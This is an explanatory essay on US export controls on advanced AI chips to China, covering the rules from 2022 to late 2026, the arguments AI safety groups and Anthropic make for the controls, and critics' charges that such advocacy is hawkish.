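# AI safety organizations' advocacy for chip export controls and the charge of hawkishness

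## What the chip controls restrict and who disputes them

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. These chip export controls ban some sales and require the seller to get a licence for others. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Much of their support comes from members of Congress and former officials who regard China as a military rival, and some comes from people whose main worry is AI itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and a group of think tanks concerned with severe AI risks have argued for the controls, and have pressed harder since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones.

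Critics call these advocates hawks, a non-neutral label that in this debate means people who favour strict restrictions on China to preserve a US advantage.

### The chips and the firms that make them

An AI chip is a processor that performs a huge number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Training a model consists mostly of this arithmetic, and so does running it afterwards, which engineers call inference. Companies wire thousands of these chips together in data centers. A developer with more of the resulting computing power, called compute, can train a larger model or serve more users. A frontier model, one at or near the highest capability reached so far, takes tens of thousands of chips or more.

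Very few firms can supply advanced AI chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them, with AMD a smaller competitor, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's designs. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced kind. Japanese firms supply other essential tools. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over many foreign-made chips if American technology or software was used to produce them, so its rules can stop a factory in Taiwan from filling a Chinese order.

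The controls rest on the idea that chips are a chokepoint, so whoever lacks them falls behind. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes this, arguing that smugglers get around the rules and that developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms. Its main example is DeepSeek, which publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A developer short of chips can also use distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's outputs to gain some of that model's abilities. But Chatham House grants that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute. A lab that does well with few chips would presumably do better with many, so DeepSeek's efficiency is weaker evidence against the controls than it first appears.

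### The rules from October 2022 to December 2026

BIS issued the first rule on October 7, 2022. It applied to chips that exceeded both of two limits, one on processing speed and one on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's H100 exceeded both. Nvidia then legally sold China the H800, essentially an H100 with slower connections. On October 17, 2023, BIS closed this gap by dropping the connection test and judging chips mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers the chip works on. The H100 and H800 both score just under 16,000. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scores about 2,400, but it has a lot of fast memory, which makes it much more useful for inference than you would expect from that score.

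The Biden administration's last move was the diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely. Most other countries were in a middle tier with national caps equivalent to about 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, though buyers there could get more by accepting security conditions. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes were in the bottom tier and could not buy them. The rule also introduced a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. Anthropic supported the rule and proposed changes to it.

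Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025 and, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress, gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". No replacement came for eighteen months. The rule remained formally in place but nobody enforced it, and companies could not be sure which parts of the older guidance it contained still applied.

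Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that the administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed itself about three months later. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied the president in person, arguing that America is better off if China depends on US-designed chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that the remark angered Chinese officials so much that they told developers not to buy the H20.

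The H200 is a far larger concession, with more than six times the H20's processing score. President Trump said in late 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, that he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers, and BIS changed the rules on January 15, 2026. Until then officials had applied a presumption of denial, refusing a licence unless the applicant could show good reason to grant one. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 TPP and stay under a limit on memory speed. Under the new rule, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States, American buyers must not face delays as a result, and an independent US laboratory must test samples before export. A separate arrangement put a 25% tariff on the chips passing through the United States on their way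 to China.

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then Beijing was increasingly the obstacle, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August under China's own import licences. Most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

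Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping any. She gave no reason. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, adds that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter China. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of that stock as sales or the count is too high.

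The newest rule covers rented computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the cloud is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore use chips in Malaysia, for example, that would have needed a licence to be shipped to it in China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, restricts this access. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies a "significant" volume of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s. Clusters that train frontier models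 are far larger, so the limit should catch almost any serious training run. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk of diversion, though American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports. It also formally ends the diffusion rule. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rental deals "contestable" and says they may lead to litigation.

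As of early December 2026, American exporters can apply to sell China the H200 or weaker chips, and their applications are judged on the merits. Applications to sell stronger chips, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell line, still face a presumption of denial. Large-scale rental needs a licence wherever the chips are. None of this looks very settled. The public can comment on the November rule until January 19, 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, even though BIS is the agency in charge. China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) mentions reported differences between the Treasury and Commerce secretaries over chip exports, and the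 Senate Banking Committee planned to question both of them in early December.

### Reinsch on hawks and doves

The dispute over how tightly to control technology is much older than AI. William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce for export administration, describes the two sides in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. He wrote the column for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, after the administration put export controls on Anthropic's own most advanced models. Hawks want to keep American technology at home. Reinsch says they assume that it is better than everyone else's and always will be, and that the costs of withholding it are small. Doves, a label he offers with a question mark, think strict controls push other countries to develop substitutes that may surpass the original. They would sell American technology everywhere and make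 it the world's standard.

Reinsch thinks both the hawks and the doves are wrong. He says the hawks overlook that lost sales hurt companies that fund their next generation of products from current revenue, and that bans create foreign competitors. His precedents include night vision equipment and communications satellites. The doves, he says, overlook that if American chips go everywhere, some will reach China and Russia through careless sellers or criminals, which matters far more now than it did when the United States had no close competitor. He sees no right answer in between and falls back on the advice to run faster.

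Events in 2026 complicate both sides' arguments. Washington offered the H200 and Beijing mostly declined it, which weakens the argument that sales would keep China dependent. Opponents of the controls can reply that the earlier bans set Beijing on this course, and the sales figures are not enough to tell whether they did. On leakage, Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips that the United States has never allowed into China. Some of that training may have taken place in rented data centers abroad, so not all of it necessarily involved smuggling.

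Reinsch's description of a hawk also does not fully fit the AI safety advocates. Someone can want the United States to keep a lead (the gap, in months or in compute, between the best American models and the best Chinese ones) for a few critical years without believing that American technology will always be superior. But the drawback he points to still applies to them, because if the controls speed up the development of a Chinese chip industry, the lead may shrink during the years when they most want it.

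### The parties and the charges

Anthropic is nearly alone among the large AI developers in supporting chip export controls. Industry groups that represent the others lobbied hard against new export control bills in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Senators had arranged to attach those bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Anthropic's closest allies are the safety-aligned think tanks, meaning policy institutes whose staff, funding or stated aims are closely tied to reducing severe risks from advanced AI. Many have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety work.

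Security conservatives want much the same rules for a different reason. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the November rule by saying that America's best chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". His statement is about winning a race, and he does not mention the danger that AI might pose to everyone. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, has made a similar argument, accusing Trump of handing China the technology it needs to win.

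Nvidia and the other chip sellers lead the opposition and have a lot of money at stake. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News. Huang has been the industry's best-known advocate of selling to China.

Critics on the left have little sympathy for either the security hawks or the chip sellers. Phenomenal World treats the two as partners in one bloc who disagree about where the profits lie, and it holds that the controls have probably spurred Chinese innovation at least as much as they contained it. Some scholars of China argue that American advocates misread what Beijing wants from AI and how it responds to pressure. Other critics, within the AI safety movement, share Anthropic's fears about the technology but think that a contest with China makes the danger worse.

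These critics make three charges against the safety advocates, though few make all three. The first is commercial self-interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and a policy that denies them chips protects its business whether or not it improves safety. The second is that safety groups, by presenting AI as a race that the United States must win, increase hostility between the two countries and push both governments to build faster and with less care. The third is that the controls and the campaign for them reduce the trust that Washington and Beijing would need to agree on limits to dangerous AI.

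## Why AI safety groups want chips restricted

Safety advocates give four reasons for keeping advanced chips out of China. A lead over China would give American developers time to be careful. Powerful AI would help an authoritarian government repress its own people and overpower other countries. Fewer chips in fewer places would slow dangerous development, or make a pause easier. Governments that control chips can check where the chips are and how they are used, which a future treaty would need. Advocates often combine two or three of these reasons, although they rest on different premises and sometimes conflict.

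### The buffer argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set this argument out in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. If the two countries are level, he said, both have every reason to keep pushing, and anyone who proposes an American safety law will hear that China would jump ahead. He thinks that objection is correct. But if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months of the lead on making its systems safe and still be in front. Written out, the argument runs:

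1. Developers need extra time to make the most powerful models safe.
2. They will not take that time if Chinese developers are level with them.
3. Chip controls keep Chinese developers well behind.
4. American developers will spend part of the resulting lead on safety.
5. Therefore the United States should restrict China's access to chips.

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* applies this to research on what happens inside a model. He thinks well-enforced controls could give the United States a lead of one or two years over China, and that this could decide whether researchers can reliably detect faults such as deception before the most powerful models arrive. Without controls, he expects both countries to build those models at the same time.

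The premise most open to doubt is that developers would use the lead to slow down, and Amodei doubts it himself. In a footnote to the same essay, he is "quite skeptical" that even companies in democracies could slow down to address risk, because AI is worth so much money. In the interview, he said the whole approach might be futile. His answer is legislation, which would bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google equally, so none of them would lose ground by obeying it. Nothing comparable binds two rival states. The legislation also has to be passed, and in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei was still asking for compulsory outside testing of the largest models and a government power to block their release.

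The American lead is also shorter than the argument implies. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, puts the best American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington tightens the rules. Taking six months out of a lead of several months would leave little or nothing.

### The autocracy argument

1. Powerful AI will let a government watch, police and fight with far fewer people, so it will depend much less on their willingness to obey.
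2. A country with much better AI than its rivals could overpower them.
3. China's is the only authoritarian government close to having such AI.
4. Withholding chips will keep it behind during the years that decide who has the advantage.
5. Therefore the United States should withhold them.

Amodei makes this argument most fully in *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026. He describes AI that reads all of a country's communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, and drone armies that need almost no soldiers. He argues that nuclear weapons might not deter an attacker, because powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. He writes that refusing to sell China chips and chipmaking tools is perhaps the most important single thing the United States can do. He also worries about democratic governments and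 AI companies abusing the technology, and wants legal limits on both.

Anthropic adds present-day examples, including facial recognition and biometric data collection in Xinjiang and the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles. Xinjiang shows what the Chinese state will do with AI, but the state carried out that surveillance without frontier models, so a chip shortage would limit future repression more than it would undo what already exists.

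The argument for controls depends mostly on its assumption about timing, because controls delay China without stopping it. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years, but that this hardly mattered because the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. He thinks AI that helps build better AI could then let the leader pull away permanently. If that is wrong, a two-year delay would only postpone the problem by two years.

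Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls*, a response to the December 2025 decision on the H200, argues that the case for strict controls depends on superintelligence being near, and that progress had instead levelled off. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task. The claim that progress had levelled off is out of date. By June 2026 models were writing most of the code at the major AI companies, and in April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. But the article is right that the case for strict controls depends on superintelligence being near, so anyone who expects AI to change military power slowly has much less reason to accept the autocracy argument.

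### The slowdown argument

1. Training a dangerous model takes many thousands of specialized chips.
2. If fewer countries and developers have them, dangerous development goes more slowly and fewer parties have to agree to a pause.
3. Export controls reduce the number that do.
4. Therefore export controls reduce the danger.

The Silicon Ranch blog post *Export Controls Are AI Safety* makes this case by analogy with nuclear weapons. The author thinks it best to stop their spread and also cooperate on safety, but would rather stop their spread without cooperation than rely on diplomacy with no restrictions. The author also concedes that American researchers tend to assume, without examining the question, that the United States should control advanced AI, perhaps with other democracies, and wrongly expect Chinese colleagues to agree.

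Export controls may not slow AI down overall. Factories can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so one that China cannot buy is available to an American data center. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, counts this in favour of the controls in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. That makes sense for someone who mainly fears a Chinese lead, but it is a problem for someone who wants AI to develop more slowly, because the developers of the most advanced models are American and may end up with more chips.

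The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants to halt the development of superintelligence because it thinks building it with present methods would probably lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Its export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment would apply mainly to countries that refuse to join. China would be a founding member, so the treaty is not an argument for the present American export rules.

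Limits on chips would not be enough either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a cluster one twenty-seventh of the size could do the same job after three years. Their draft therefore also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Export controls on hardware do not cover such research.

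### The verification argument

1. The United States and China will not keep to limits on AI unless each can check on the other.
2. Chips are the easiest thing to check, because they are expensive physical objects from a handful of suppliers.
3. Export controls give governments the records, inspections and security features that checking requires.
4. Therefore governments should keep the controls and build verification into them.

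Inspectors have to know where a chip is before they can inspect it or shut it down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors, building chips that can confirm their own location, and gathering chips into registered data centers. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require any group of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility.

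The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank in Washington, released *Secure, Governable Chips*, an early report on how security features built into chips could reduce the risks from powerful AI while protecting users' privacy. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would use export rules to get such features built. An existing exemption lets a foreign company buy a limited quantity of AI chips each year without a licence. The proposal would lower that limit except for chips with features that help detect smuggling or hinder misuse.

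But a ban serves this purpose poorly. If American companies sell no chips to China, the chips there will be either smuggled or Chinese-made, and Huawei's chips will not have American security features. Scher and colleagues also think remote checks are too immature to rely on, partly because an owner can decline to update a chip's software. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips and would have to find those already in use as well as new ones.

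Someone who cared only about verification might therefore prefer to sell China chips that report their location, or to rent it computing power in monitored data centers. Silicon Ranch suggests blocking all chip sales but giving Chinese companies broad access to cloud computing, with checks for dangerous work. The United States did roughly the opposite in 2026, making H200 sales possible in January and restricting large-scale rental in November.

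### Where the groups stand

Anthropic relies mainly on the buffer and autocracy arguments, though Amodei also wrote in June 2026 that safety advocates had pursued chip controls as one of several policies that keep options open. The Institute for Progress, a Washington innovation policy think tank, also supports tight controls. Other advocates rely on its estimates of the compute at stake, and it helped publish the *Playbook*.

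IAPS is most concerned with enforcement. Its *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* calls the January 2026 guidelines tough but their enforcement weak, and warns that no law prevents the administration from extending the policy to Nvidia's stronger Blackwell and Rubin chips. IAPS has also worked on countering chip smuggling and proposed a whistleblower reward programme for export violations, modelled on one at the Securities and Exchange Commission.

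MIRI supports chip tracking and controls as parts of a halt, and rejects the strategy that the buffer argument serves. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four possible futures. In one, based partly on Amodei's writing, the US government races to build advanced AI and gain control over its development worldwide. They rate the risks of losing control of AI, of war and of a lasting bad regime as high in that future, and only the risk of misuse by smaller actors as low. They prefer building an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop AI development everywhere, and using it at some point.

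The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, takes a different approach. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote a strategy under which governments would track high-end chips, somewhat as they do fissile material, to keep them from rogue actors. As Barnett and Scher describe it, the strategy also relies on great powers restraining one another by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. This creates a problem for the buffer argument, because a country that pulls far ahead gives its rivals a reason to carry out the threat.

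PauseAI, a campaign group, wants to stop the most advanced development altogether. When asked about China, it calls for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign. This answer, which Alexander quotes, concerns guarantees and enforcement and does not mention restricting China's access to chips. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, is close to MIRI on whether the technology should be built yet. Scher and colleagues list his *Keep the Future Human* among the proposals to prevent it until people are ready. That alone does not commit him or the institute to any view on selling H200s to China.

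### Racing and halting

The buffer argument assumes that the United States keeps developing AI at close to full speed. It might pause for a few months, but only because it is sure of staying ahead. The halting version of the slowdown argument assumes that the United States may stop, possibly for decades. Either argument can justify the same chip rule, but the plans for what to do once the rule is in place are incompatible.

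Amodei calls stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and nobody could make them stop. He thinks only "a slight moderation" is possible, and only by withholding chips from them. He is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but sees some chance of an agreement on biological weapons. In 2025 he told ChinaTalk that people who want a pause should first produce compelling evidence of the danger, because nothing less would persuade two competing superpowers.

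Scher and colleagues partly agree with Amodei's diagnosis. They estimate that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They conclude that Washington needs a treaty with Beijing, whereas Amodei concludes that it needs a bigger lead. His proposed coalition of democracies would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries, while MIRI's plan would put China on the governing council and let it inspect American data centers. People also disagree about whether imposing controls now would push Beijing towards such a deal or away from it.

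Amodei makes both the buffer and autocracy arguments, but they are also in tension. The worse a Chinese lead would be, the harder it is to justify giving up any of the American lead for the sake of caution. He acknowledges this tension and favors export controls because they ease it by slowing a rival, which widens the gap without requiring the United States to hurry.

### What safety rules cost, compared with chip policy

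Alexander estimates that AI safety rules would only slightly reduce the United States' lead over China, while opponents of regulation often say such rules would lose it the race. He considers rules such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mainly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities, report the results and not retaliate against whistleblowers. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already run such tests, cost perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year, so he allows $25 million for a company to do the same. That is about a thousandth of the cost of training a next-generation model, which might be $25 billion or more. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delay would raise the figure to about 1%. He adds perhaps another 1% for likely future demands, such as outside audits and location checks on chips.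 With both included, a country that could have trained a model ten times larger than China's could train one about 9.8 times larger.

Chip policy could greatly change the US lead over China in compute. Alexander cites an Institute for Progress projection of how much compute the two countries would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if smuggling stopped, 10 times as much if it continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips to China. He accuses some opponents of safety rules of inconsistency because they warn about losing the AI race but support those sales.

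Rohit Krishnan's reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* (Strange Loop Canon), accepts much of this. Krishnan thinks chip embargoes are "probably good", even though they help Huawei. But he disputes the 1 to 2% estimate. He points out that Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but slows the company down by much more than that. He argues that safety rules would likewise add meetings, approvals and legal uncertainty, and might put off some of the young researchers the companies want to hire.

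Krishnan also questions Alexander's belief that China is content to stay a year or two behind and win by applying AI faster. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says he believes in superintelligence, and Beijing can redirect money quickly when it sees an opportunity. Krishnan would judge each regulation separately because he thinks the answer depends on several unknowns, including how fast AI improves, how hard it is to make safe and how soon China can catch up.

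The objection about delay is a good one, and Alexander's own numbers help to show how much it matters. He reckons that ten times the compute is worth a lead of one to two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute advantage, a 2% cost would shorten it by less than a week. A rule that delayed every American model by three months would do more than ten times as much damage as he allows for. But on the same conversion, a fall from 31 times as much compute to twice as much would shorten the lead by more than a year. That probably overstates the loss, because the projection counts only chips added in one year, not those already installed. Even so, the rules would have to cause very long delays to matter as much as chip policy.

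Neither writer estimates what the kind of caution at issue in the buffer argument would require. Amodei talks of using six months of a twenty-four-month lead, or a quarter of it, while Alexander's 1 to 2% covers tests, audits and paperwork. If safety required only those measures, American developers would hardly need a lead to carry them out.

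## Anthropic's case after DeepSeek

### The op-ed with Matt Pottinger

On January 6, 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, the *Wall Street Journal* published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, by Amodei and Matt Pottinger. Pottinger was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term and chairs the China program at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Amodei and Pottinger predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. They thought that whoever advanced most in the next four years would be much stronger for decades, because gains in AI build on one another.

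Amodei and Pottinger thought the existing controls were working but had a loophole. Chinese companies were using shell companies to set up data centers in countries that could still import advanced American chips. The two men wanted Washington to supply data centers in such countries only if they met verifiable security standards and promised not to help China's AI efforts. They also wanted the government to track exports of AI hardware and keep the largest data centers in the United States and its closest partners. A week later, the Biden administration announced the diffusion rule, which had much the same aims, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The announcement came too soon for the op-ed to have shaped the rule.

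Skeptics said countries facing these conditions would buy Chinese chips instead. Amodei and Pottinger replied that Huawei's best chips were much weaker than Nvidia's and that Huawei was struggling even to supply China. They knew of no sizeable cluster of Huawei AI chips outside China.

The op-ed called for the government to assess the national security threats from AI systems, and it welcomed Trump's plans to speed up data center construction and cut regulation. It did not make the buffer argument, that American developers should use a lead to go more slowly. Someone who knew nothing else about Anthropic would have taken it for an ordinary security conservative's case against China. A month later, on ChinaTalk, Amodei explained how controls might allow more time for safety work.

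### Whether DeepSeek broke the cost trend

Later in January, DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. DeepSeek had reported spending only about $6 million to train V3, the model R1 was built on, which raised the question of what chip controls could achieve if a Chinese company could do so well for so little. Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published on January 29, argues that the release made the controls "even more existentially important".

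Amodei starts from two trends. The first is that spending more on training makes models steadily better. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. The second is that better methods and chips lower the price of any given level of ability, so an idea that doubles efficiency brings the 40% model down to $5 million. Amodei guesses that the price falls to about a quarter each year.

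Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and he treats it as roughly a year older than V3. After a year of falling costs, a model as good as Sonnet should have cost a quarter as much. V3 was also weaker than the best American models, by an amount that Amodei puts at a factor of two in training cost. Multiplying the two gives the saving that nobody should have found surprising:

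4 (one year of falling costs) × 2 (a weaker model) = 8

On these figures, V3 was unusually cheap only if the comparable American models cost more than $48 million (eight times $6 million).

The fourfold figure matters a lot here, and it is a guess. A 2020 paper by Amodei's team suggested a gain of 1.68-fold a year from better algorithms alone, and he thinks progress has sped up since. Scher and colleagues use an estimate between the two for their draft treaty, in which the computation needed falls threefold each year.

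| Assumed yearly fall in cost | Normal saving for a model like V3 | American training cost at which $6 million is normal |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 8-fold | $48 million |
| 3-fold | 6-fold | $36 million |
| 1.68-fold | 3.4-fold | $20 million |

Anthropic has not published Sonnet's exact cost. If it was $30 million, V3 was five times cheaper. That saving is ordinary if costs fall threefold or fourfold a year, but well ahead of the trend if they fall 1.68-fold. Amodei also rounds in his own favor. Elsewhere in the essay he says that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. Over that period, a fourfold yearly fall gives a normal saving of 4.5 to 6.3 times, a range that still includes V3's fivefold saving. He is therefore probably right that V3 was roughly on trend, but his suggestion that it fell short of the trend is weaker.

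Amodei credits DeepSeek with real engineering advances in V3, and thinks it significant that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected savings. R1 impressed him less. It added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and keeps what works, and this stage was so new that several companies could make big gains with little money. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found it strange that he left out R1-Zero, a version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone and that some researchers thought more important than R1.

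The $6 million also covers only one training run. DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion, and Amodei guessed that the big American companies had two or three times as many. (He had said in interviews that all 50,000 were H100s, and corrected this in a footnote.) DeepSeek was well equipped and had good engineers, so its success is weak evidence of what a company without chips could do.

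### One AI power or two

Amodei argued that cheaper training does not reduce the demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on better models. He expected them to keep doing this until they had AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything. He thought this would take millions of chips, cost at least tens of billions of dollars, and most likely happen in 2026 or 2027.

Amodei argued that American companies would have the chips they needed, while China could not make enough good ones and would have to get American-designed chips. If China got them, there would be a "bipolar" world with two AI powers, and he thought China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a while, and they might make their lead last because AI can help build better AI. He concluded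 that well-enforced export controls were the most important factor in deciding which of these worlds came about.

He argued that smuggling cannot grow large enough to defeat the plan, because people can hide $1 billion of trade, but $10 billion is hard to hide and $100 billion is harder. His figures for DeepSeek imply a price of about $20,000 a chip, so a million chips would cost about $20 billion and five million about $100 billion.

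Amodei took DeepSeek's stock of chips as a sign that the controls worked. It was reportedly a mix of H100s, which the rules had always kept from China, H800s, probably bought before BIS banned them in October 2023, and H20s, which were still legal. He reasoned that without effective controls, DeepSeek would have bought only H100s. But he told ChinaTalk that about 10,000 of the 50,000 chips were H100s, so DeepSeek could have bought the other four-fifths legally. The bans had lowered the quality of its chips but had not made them scarce. None of these numbers came from DeepSeek, and Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had complied fully with the rules.

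This is why Amodei also wanted to ban the H20. It is poor at the first stage of training but good at generating text, and reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of trial answers. China was also buying it in bulk. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), its April submission to the Commerce Department, cites press reports that Nvidia shipped a million H20s to China in 2024 and that Chinese companies then ordered 1.3 million more. China could therefore get its "millions of chips" without smuggling, though a million H20s have the same total processing score as only about 150,000 H100s. When the Trump administration began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia estimated that it would lose $5.5 billion in revenue as a result, according to *U.S. Tightens Grip on AI Chips*.

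The essay mixes factual claims with claims of very different kinds. The factual ones concern how fast training costs fall, how good V3 was, which chips DeepSeek had and how far behind Huawei was. Evidence can settle these, though some of it was private or second-hand in January 2025, and outsiders had to take Amodei's word for what Anthropic had spent.

Amodei is forecasting when he says that the model he describes will need millions of chips and arrive in 2026 or 2027, that smuggling will be limited, and that China will be unable to make its own chips in time. He also says a temporary lead could become permanent, but only as a possibility. If the lead stays temporary, the cost trend he cites limits how much the controls can do. If a million chips were enough for such a model in 2027 and costs fell fourfold a year, about 62,000 would be enough by 2029, not many more than DeepSeek reportedly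 had when he wrote. China would need somewhat longer, because part of the saving comes from newer chips that the controls would deny it, but the delay would still last only a few years. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a lead of more than two years was not feasible.

The LessWrong post also disputed the forecast that the United States would have the first such models to itself, since China and several other countries could steal them almost at once. One reply there was that China would still lack the chips to run stolen models on a large scale. Amodei similarly told ChinaTalk that running a stolen model is fairly easy but using it to develop the next one is much harder. He thought it possible, though "quite challenging", to keep governments from stealing the best models for two years, with help from American counterintelligence and from the models themselves. The argument for chip controls thus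 depends on security at companies like his own.

Amodei also judges that the United States and its allies should be the ones with this power. He cites the Chinese government's human rights violations and aggressive conduct abroad, and he expects that it would behave worse if it matched the United States in AI. A reader could accept every number in the essay and still think the world would be safer with two AI powers that restrain each other than with one that nobody can restrain, because his calculations don't address that question.

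### What Amodei would share with China

Amodei wrote that he did not see DeepSeek as an adversary and that its staff seemed to him to be "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology". He objected that they are beholden to an authoritarian government. On ChinaTalk he said that he had no quarrel with Chinese people and that his view of the whole subject would be completely different if China had taken a more liberal path. He hoped DeepSeek's engineers would come to work in the United States, or at least take AI risks seriously. He would be happy for them to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

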